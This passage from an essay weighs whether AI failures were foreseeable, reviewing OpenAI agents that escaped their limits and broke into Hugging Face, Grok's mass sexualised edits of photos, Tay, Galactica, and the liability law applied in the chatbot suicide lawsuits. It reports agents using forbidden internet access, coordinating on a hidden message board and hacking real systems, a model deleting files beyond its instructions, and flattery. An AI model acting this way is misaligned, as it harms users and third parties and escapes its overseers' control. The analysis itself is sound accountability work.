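Different people also knew about different parts of the problem. One team had seen the messages and the forbidden internet access in May, and the June responders knew about the message board. The leaders who handled the July 5 incident had the authority to keep the tests off, but according to OpenAI, they did not know about the board or what the agents' communication meant. They therefore made their decision without the most important evidence.

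Pausing the tests in June would have delayed some measurements of what the models could do. By late July OpenAI had stopped all work on the model mainly responsible, delayed other training and begun rebuilding part of its research systems. An earlier pause would have been far less disruptive, although nobody could have known on June 27 how much disruption would follow.

OpenAI later concluded that it might have responded sooner to some of these signals. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, overstates that conclusion. OpenAI didn't say that responding sooner could have prevented the break-in, though it might well have.

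The company also described the incident as an outlier caused by "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". That is unconvincing as a description of this kind of failure, because agents had already escaped their limits in May and again in June, though it is fair for the particular attack, since nobody could have predicted that it would hit Hugging Face or happen on July 11.

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, Anthropic and Meta both said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing before release. If any of those incidents happened before OpenAI's, publishing it promptly would have given OpenAI a clear outside warning.

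Outsiders can't fully check the early part of this timeline. OpenAI had the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigate the agents' behavior, but *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only July 7 to July 13. Both early signals came before that period, so the public has only the company's account of them. Even by that account, staff had received a warning and let the work continue.

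### Grok, January 2026

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI and built into the social network X, both of which Elon Musk controlled. Around New Year 2026, X users discovered that they could reply to a photograph of a woman and ask Grok to put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the altered picture publicly. Some of the pictures showed children.

The New York Times (2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from December 31 to January 8, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. Not all of these were sexual. In a sample of 20,000 images from the last week of December, AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that about half showed people, mostly women, wearing very little. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. These figures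 cover slightly different periods and use different definitions, but they are all consistent with Grok having made millions of sexualised images.

Maiberg (2025) had publicly reported this failure eight months earlier. *Grok AI allegedly misused to ‘Remove Clothes’ from women’s photos on X*, published on May 6, 2025, described people using Grok to undress women in photographs the women had posted. Kolina Koltai, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, had discovered the practice. Newcombe wrote in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is as Gross as You Might Expect* that Grok refused to make people entirely nude but would show them in lingerie or a bikini. The January images were largely of the same sort.

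The company seems to have responded at first, since Grok began to refuse such requests after the report, according to Digital Camera World's *The internet is calling out Grok for “nudifying” photos*. But the fix can't have been thorough. In *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, someone who worked on the image generator estimates that it complied with about 90% of the undressing requests they saw from that spring onwards. The figure is only one worker's impression, but a post in June complaining about the same behaviour received more than 27 million views.

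The most precise warning came on August 14, 2025, ten days after xAI released Grok Imagine, an image and video tool. Its "spicy" setting could produce nudity, but not from real photographs that users uploaded. Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI's "Grok Imagine"* (2025), a letter from 15 organisations to US law enforcement, warned that xAI could remove this limit at any moment, which "would unleash a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes". The anti-sexual-violence organisation RAINN also warned about Grok that month, according to Gizmodo's *People Spent the Holidays Asking Grok to Generate Sexual Images of Children*.

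Siddiqui and colleagues report that X's own safety teams repeatedly warned management that its AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. The teams also pointed out that X mostly found images of child abuse by matching them against a database of known ones, which would miss newly generated images. Some staff couldn't work out whom to tell at xAI. For most of 2025, xAI's safety team had two or three people, and in early December three senior employees responsible for safety announced that they were leaving.

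This account relies on former employees, some of them anonymous, and on documents the newspaper obtained. Neither company answered the newspaper's detailed questions. But the internal warnings are easier to believe because they closely match the public ones.

In December, xAI added its editing tools to X, so that anyone with an account could alter a photograph. The August letter had described a slightly different change, lifting the limit in Grok Imagine, but it had predicted the same effect. Winters (2026), writing for the Consumer Federation of America in *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok*, said the images resulted from "foreseeable and purposeful choices". A legal scholar writing in the Jamaica Gleaner (2026) called them a predictable outcome. Both wrote in January, after the change, so their judgments count for much less than the August letter.

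X first put the responsibility on users, announcing on January 3 that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On January 8 it limited image creation on X to paying users, and the following week it said it would block images of real people in revealing clothing. AI Forensics found that by January 13 and 14, the share of images showing people in minimal clothing had fallen below 10%. But Reuters' *Grok still produces sexualized images* reported that the chatbot outside X still made such images after the new limits, even when reporters told it that the person would be humiliated.

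Users could make Grok do something unexpected by asking in a few ordinary words, with hardly any of the "adversarial hacking" of prompts that Musk suggested might sometimes cause this. A tester could have made the same requests before launch in less than a minute.

The speed of the January changes shows that limits were technically easy to add. Their commercial cost is harder to judge. Daily downloads of Grok were 72% higher from January 1 to 19 than in the same part of December, and some of that growth may have come from the feature or from the scandal. A company that wanted more users had a motive to leave the tool open, but that doesn't justify letting strangers create public images of people undressed.

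X's written risk assessments were no help. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of the three annual reports X had submitted under European law mentioned Grok as a risk. One of them classed the spread of child abuse images as a "low risk item" without listing Grok, the product most likely to cause it, as a risk.

Campaigners issue many warnings about social media, and some of the harms they predict never happen. That matters less here than it did for OpenAI's testers, because journalists had already documented the failure in the same product. In Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women* (2026), three experts said the company had ignored the warnings. The refusals in May are evidence against that claim if it means the company did nothing at all. But after months of specific warnings, the December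 launch made a documented abuse easier and available to more people.

### Tay and Galactica

Microsoft's Twitter chatbot, Tay, is still a common example in arguments about foreseeability. Microsoft released it in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users had taught it to post racist messages. The company said it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this particular attack. On that account, Microsoft knew that people would try to corrupt the chatbot but hadn't tested the method they used, so Scott and Yampolskiy's label of "accidental" seems generous.

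Meta released Galactica, a language model for scientific work, in November 2022 and took down the public demonstration three days later, after scientists showed that it wrote fluent, authoritative-sounding nonsense, including references to papers that didn't exist. Weidinger and colleagues had described the danger of false information a year earlier. Meta's launch page also warned that the model could make things up, so the company foresaw the failure and relied on a disclaimer to deal with it.

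### Failures without a warning

No well-documented failure of a released AI product clearly came without an earlier warning of the same kind. Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 seems to have been new in its details, but it is a form of reward hacking, which OpenAI had studied for years, and it did little harm. The "bursting" of adaptive industrial controllers is a stronger candidate for a failure without warning, but those machines have little in common with today's AI products.

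Emergent misalignment would have qualified if a company had released an affected product in 2024 and the product had hurt someone, but researchers found the effect in an experiment instead.

This doesn't prove that every failure is foreseeable. An investigator who knows how a product failed knows which warning to look for, but a developer has to pick it out from thousands of others before release.

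### Sorting the cases

| Case | Earliest specific warning | What the developer did | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| None clearly documented | None | Could not have tested for it | Unknown |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | Published research from 2022 | Had no launch test for sycophancy | Known but untested |
| Tay, 2016 | Microsoft's own expectation of abuse | Prepared for other attacks | Known but untested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's deletions, 2026 | OpenAI's tests and staff use before release | Judged the rate low and released the model | Tested but overruled |
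| Hugging Face, 2026 | An internal team's observation in late May | Let the tests continue in June and resumed them in July | Warned of but not acted on |
| Grok, 2026 | A news report in May 2025 | Added refusals, then made editing easier | Warned of but not acted on |
| Galactica, 2022 | Published research from 2021 | Added a disclaimer | Warned of but not acted on |

The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. Someone who gives more weight to the testers' unease could call the GPT-4o update "tested but overruled", and Galactica's disclaimer was at least a small action. The categories are still useful because each calls for a different remedy. A company that didn't test for a known failure needs a new test, but if it had the result and released the product anyway, another test won't help and it should change how it makes release decisions. At OpenAI in July 2026 and at X, a large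 part of the problem was that people who saw the danger couldn't get the information to someone who would act on it.

"Tested but overruled" is also the category in which the developer is most likely to have been right to release. OpenAI had evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped more often than its predecessor, but it also had to consider how rarely this happened and what users would gain, so a bad outcome doesn't by itself show that releasing the model was a bad decision.

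### Why famous cases mislead

The table doesn't show that nearly all AI failures are foreseeable, because its cases are not a random sample. A failure is a better news story if somebody ignored a warning. Imagine 100 serious failures, of which 40 followed a clear warning. If journalists cover half of those 40 but only a tenth of the other 60, the public will hear about 20 failures with a warning and six without. Warnings will then seem to precede 77% of failures, when the true share is 40%.

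Secrecy has the opposite effect, because a failure can look unforeseen when nobody publishes or leaks the internal record, even if many people at the company expected it. In the cases here, OpenAI published unusually detailed accounts of two of the failures, and former employees talked to reporters about Grok.

Records of past failures also leave out most warnings that worked, because when a developer fixes a fault before launch, there is usually no incident to study. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is a rare exception, and the public knows of it mainly because people were expecting the model.

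A fairer study would draw incidents at random from a database, look equally hard for warnings before each one, and include releases that went well. Assessors who didn't know the outcomes could read the records of both groups up to the day of the release decision and say which releases they would have stopped. If they would have stopped most of the successful ones too, that would be a reason to forgive the developers who went ahead with releases that failed. Such a study would need internal records that companies rarely share voluntarily.

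## What the law expects developers to foresee

A court hearing a lawsuit over an AI failure has to judge the developer much as an outside investigator would, but the court also decides who pays. One common claim is *negligence*, a failure to take reasonable care. As Rane explains in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, the person suing has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused actual damage.

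### The kind of harm, not its exact course

Courts generally ask whether a reasonable person could have foreseen the kind of harm, not the exact way it happened. In the British case *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers left an open manhole in an Edinburgh street with paraffin lamps around it. A boy of eight knocked a lamp into the hole, and the vapour exploded and burned him badly. The boy won because anyone could have expected a child to get burned by a lamp, even though hardly anyone would have expected an explosion.

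Soon afterwards, in *Doughty v Turner*, another court took a narrower view. A cover fell into a vat of very hot liquid at a factory, reacted with it and caused an eruption that burned a worker. The judges accepted that a splash was foreseeable but treated the eruption as a different kind of accident, so the worker lost. A developer's lawyers will therefore describe a failure as narrowly as they can, and the injured person's lawyers will describe it broadly.

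The defence that a model's output was unpredictable is weaker than it sounds. If a chatbot tells someone to stop taking their heart medication, the developer may be right that nobody could have predicted that exact reply. But the user needs to show only that a competent developer could have expected the model to give dangerous medical advice.

The rate matters when a court decides whether the developer was careful enough. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed that leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the loss, L:

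B < P × L.

Suppose a developer expects bad medical advice to cause 100 injuries a year, at $100,000 each, and a filter would prevent half of them. The filter would prevent $5 million in harm a year. Leaving it out would be negligent under this test if the filter costs $2 million a year, but not if it costs $20 million. Courts seldom have figures this good, and juries usually decide what is reasonable without arithmetic.

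A developer can still win if nobody knew of that kind of failure. Someone hurt in 2024 by a model with emergent misalignment would have had trouble proving negligence, because researchers hadn't yet described it. The developer can also argue that something else caused the harm, a defence that has mattered more in the chatbot cases so far.

### Defective designs and missing warnings

Under *strict product liability*, which most US states recognise, a company may have to pay damages even if it was careful. The injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

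Foreseeability still matters in product liability, though less than in negligence. Under one widely used test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the product's foreseeable risks. California, where many of the ChatGPT lawsuits are, also lets plaintiffs win by showing that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. A company there must warn of risks it knew about and risks that the best scientific knowledge of the time could have revealed.

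| Claim | What the injured person has to show | What has to be foreseeable |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer didn't take reasonable care | The general kind of harm |
| Defective design | A safer design was feasible, or the product was less safe than consumers expect | The risk, or at least the way the person used the product |
| Failure to warn | A proper warning would have prevented the harm | A risk that was known or that science could have revealed |

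In a design claim against a companion chatbot company, a plaintiff might argue that it should have checked users' ages or ended conversations about suicide. In a warning claim, the plaintiff might argue that it should have told parents about the danger. Warnings cost less than redesigns, but they don't protect people who never see them, such as the women whose photographs Grok altered.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

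The first major case to test these rules on a chatbot was in Florida. Sewell Setzer, aged 14, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on the Character.AI app, mainly with chatbots that imitated characters from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google.

In May 2025, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida refused to dismiss most of Garcia's claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. At that stage the judge had to assume that her allegations were true, so the ruling doesn't establish what the companies knew.

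Garcia alleged that the founders had tried to release an earlier chatbot, LaMDA, while working at Google in 2021, and that Google had refused on safety grounds. Google employees had warned that users might "ascribe too much meaning to the text", quoting a research paper published that year. The founders then left and launched Character.AI. If this is true, they had heard a specific warning, backed by published research, before they decided to release their own chatbot.

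The companies argued that they owed Sewell no duty because they had no special relationship with him. The judge agreed that Garcia had cited no legal authority for comparing control over an app to a hospital's custody of a patient. But Florida law also imposes a duty on anyone who creates a "generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others" and can control it. Garcia's allegations were enough to meet that test, and she didn't have to show that anyone could have predicted what a chatbot would say to her son.

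The judge also treated the app as a product, but only for claims about its design. Garcia could bring product liability claims over the lack of age checks and the chatbots' human mannerisms, such as appearing to type and stutter, but not over the ideas the chatbots expressed. The companies had argued that the US Constitution protects a chatbot's output as speech, but the judge was "not prepared" to accept this so early in the case.

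The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury could decide the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the lawsuit.

Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling matters. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for practitioners, treats it as confirmation that courts are extending their design-based approach from social media to chatbots. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, warns that early wins like this one may give false hope about how such lawsuits will end. The sceptical reading seems safer for now, because this was one trial judge's preliminary ruling and other courts don't have to follow it.

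### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI over his death in 2025. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, they claim, in both strict liability and negligence, that ChatGPT had a defective design and that OpenAI failed to warn of its dangers. To show prior knowledge, they allege that OpenAI rushed its safety testing of GPT-4o, and that its systems flagged hundreds of Adam's messages for self-harm while the conversations continued. The second allegation is stronger because it would mean that OpenAI had information about the particular person in danger, and not only about a kind of harm.

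OpenAI mainly argues that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's claims that he had suicidal thoughts for years before using the chatbot and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. A jury may take that number as evidence that the safeguards worked, but it may also help his parents, who can ask why the conversations continued after so many signs of danger.

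On February 3, 2026, a California judge combined the Raines' case with 11 others as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), over the Raines' objection, and paused them until the court assigned a trial judge. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves, according to The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

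The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) relays the lawyers' summary of eight of the cases. Five of the eight concern deaths, of people aged 16 to 48. Because some of those who died were adults, it is harder for OpenAI to argue that age checks alone would have been an adequate precaution.

By early December 2026, no court had decided whether OpenAI was liable for Adam's death. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported on December 1 that the families were still learning whether the law could hold the company responsible. A federal court may reach some of the same questions first. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reported that in April a federal judge declined to pause a separate case over two deaths because the state cases would not settle all of its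 claims.

On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly alleging that it told the public its products were safe when they were not. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the complaints rely on whistleblowers and on OpenAI's own admissions about the Hugging Face break-in. Iowa makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tested its agents. Cases like these depend less on what a hypothetical competent developer would have foreseen, because the states can compare what a company told customers with what its staff knew.

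### When a company knows about one user

Some lawsuits concern whether the developer could have predicted a single case. A woman has sued OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

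After a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, the families of seven victims sued OpenAI for failing to notify the police about the alleged attacker. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reported 30 more complaints in September.

American courts have dealt with a similar problem in psychiatry. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient killed a woman after telling his therapist that he intended to. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person.

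Unlike a therapist, a chatbot company has millions of users and knows little about most of them. Many of those who mention violence are writing fiction or venting. If one user in a million is planning an attack, and a detector catches 90% of attackers but wrongly flags one in 1,000 other users, it will flag about 1,100 innocent people for every real attacker it catches. A general duty to report every flagged user would overwhelm the police. The argument for a duty to report is much stronger once staff have read the messages and concluded that the threat is real.

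### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit decisions, to assess the risks of intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse" before anyone is harmed. The Act defines such misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. For example, the developer of a tool that screens job applicants should expect some employers to use it to decide which employees to dismiss.

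These duties were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027 at the latest, or August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025. They require developers of the most powerful models to test those models and reduce any "systemic" risks. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026.

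The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers compensation for harm caused by products marketed from December 9, 2026, and explicitly includes software. People can claim for physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and loss of data they don't use professionally. Someone whose coding agent deletes their family photographs could claim, but a company that loses its customer database could not.

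As in American strict liability, the injured person doesn't have to prove negligence. But a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that "the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This is often called the development risk defence, and member states can choose to exclude it.

The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, whether or not the manufacturer had it. In a 1997 case about the previous directive, a legal adviser to the EU's highest court illustrated the limits of accessibility with the example of research published in Chinese in a local Manchurian journal, which a European manufacturer could hardly have found. The research on sycophancy, prompt injection and invented citations is in English and free online, so a developer has almost no chance of proving that those kinds of defect could not have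 been discovered with the knowledge accessible at the time.

The defence is more plausible for very rare failures of a known kind. A developer might argue that finding a fault that occurs in one in ten million conversations would have taken 30 million test conversations. Courts will have to decide whether a defect counts as discoverable when testing for it is possible but very expensive.

The relevant date for scientific knowledge can also fall after launch. The directive refers to knowledge at the time of marketing or while the product was still under the manufacturer's control, so a company that runs a model on its own servers and keeps updating it arguably has to keep up with new research.

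### American states and the White House accord

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of those assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They don't have to hire an outside auditor. New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

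California defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk of a chatbot contributing to many suicides might never meet this definition, because each would be a separate incident, so the law would do little to make a developer assess the danger at issue in *Raine*.

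Colorado's 2024 law covers a more ordinary harm, discrimination by AI in areas such as jobs and housing. As passed, it required developers to use reasonable care to protect people from any such discrimination that was known or reasonably foreseeable. By May 2026, xAI and the US Justice Department were challenging it in court, according to Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026).

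At the federal level, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have made voluntary commitments in the White House accord of September 29, 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that they had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before anyone has settled what they should check. The accord could still affect lawsuits, because a company that promised an audit and then skipped it would find it harder to argue that it had taken reasonable care.

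### Rane's questions for courts

Rane argues that ordinary people can't foresee how an AI system will fail, because they instinctively expect it to think like a person. Developers can foresee much more if they test properly, but they have little incentive to. A court should therefore presume that AI is less predictable than people and that AI shouldn't make decisions that could seriously hurt someone. The developer could overturn this presumption with evidence, such as published studies of the model's behaviour and independent tests.

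To decide whether a particular failure was foreseeable, Rane would have courts ask:

- Did the developer test for pitfalls that researchers already knew about, such as bias?
- Did the tests use a representative sample of real uses, and did an outsider confirm this?
- Did anyone suppress or remove bad results?
- Who supplied the test data, and can outsiders examine it?
- Could unpredictable behaviour in this use cause serious harm?
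- Can a person override the system's decisions?

These questions work fairly well for the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users. OpenAI does badly on the first because it had not tested for sycophancy, a known pitfall, before launch. It does better on the second because its A/B test involved real users, though no outsider confirmed that they were representative. Outsiders can't answer the third from the published evidence, but a court could order OpenAI to hand over its records.

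The six questions are less useful for rare failures, which even a representative test can easily miss. A developer could answer all six well and still have done too little. A court should also ask how many tests the developer ran and how many people were going to use the product.

Rane is sometimes too hard on developers. She writes that the makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini don't publish any of their testing, but they publish long safety reports. She also describes a jury as unconvinced by Tesla's argument that a driver should have prevented a fatal crash involving Autopilot. The jury did hold Tesla partly responsible, but it assigned about two thirds of the blame to the driver. Users can share responsibility even when the developer should have foreseen their mistakes.

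### Does the law reward not looking?

If developers are liable only for the risks they know about, they have a reason to avoid finding out, because test results can become evidence against the company that ran them. For example, OpenAI published a warning that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes overstepped its instructions. If a user sued over deleted files, that warning would help prove that OpenAI knew of the danger. A user suing a rival that never ran the tests would not have that evidence.

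Suppose a new product has a 20% chance of containing a defect, and a test that would reveal it costs $1 million. The defect would cost $5 million to fix before launch or $50 million in compensation afterwards. If the company tests and fixes any defect, its expected cost is $2 million. If the law holds companies liable only for defects they knew about, a company that skips the test pays nothing.

Negligence law usually also holds companies liable for what they *should* have known. Under this standard, the company that doesn't test faces an expected bill of $10 million, so testing is much cheaper. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, a US appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert. They had to keep up with scientific research and test their own products.

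This works only if injured people can prove what a test would have found. If they can prove it only one time in ten, the expected cost of not testing falls from $10 million to $1 million, and it is again cheaper not to test. That is the best argument for shifting the burden of proof to the developer, as Rane proposes. The European directive shifts part of that burden. If a company defies a court order to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company can show otherwise.

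Strict liability removes more of the problem, because a company can be liable for a defective product whether or not it knew about the defect. Mandatory testing also helps, but only for the harms the law covers, so California's assessments of catastrophic risk won't reveal that a chatbot flatters its users.

Rane also suggests protecting some developers from liability if they voluntarily disclose dangers. American law already does something similar for repairs. People generally can't use a company's later safety improvements to prove that it had been negligent. Extending this rule to test results would encourage more testing, but it would also keep some of the best evidence from people who have been hurt. A narrower version could protect a developer that published the result and fixed the problem before release, but not one that found the problem and launched anyway.

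None of these replies does much to address failures that nobody has described yet. A court can't easily blame a company for not running a test that didn't exist, and a company that explores its model's behaviour more widely than its competitors may only create more evidence against itself.
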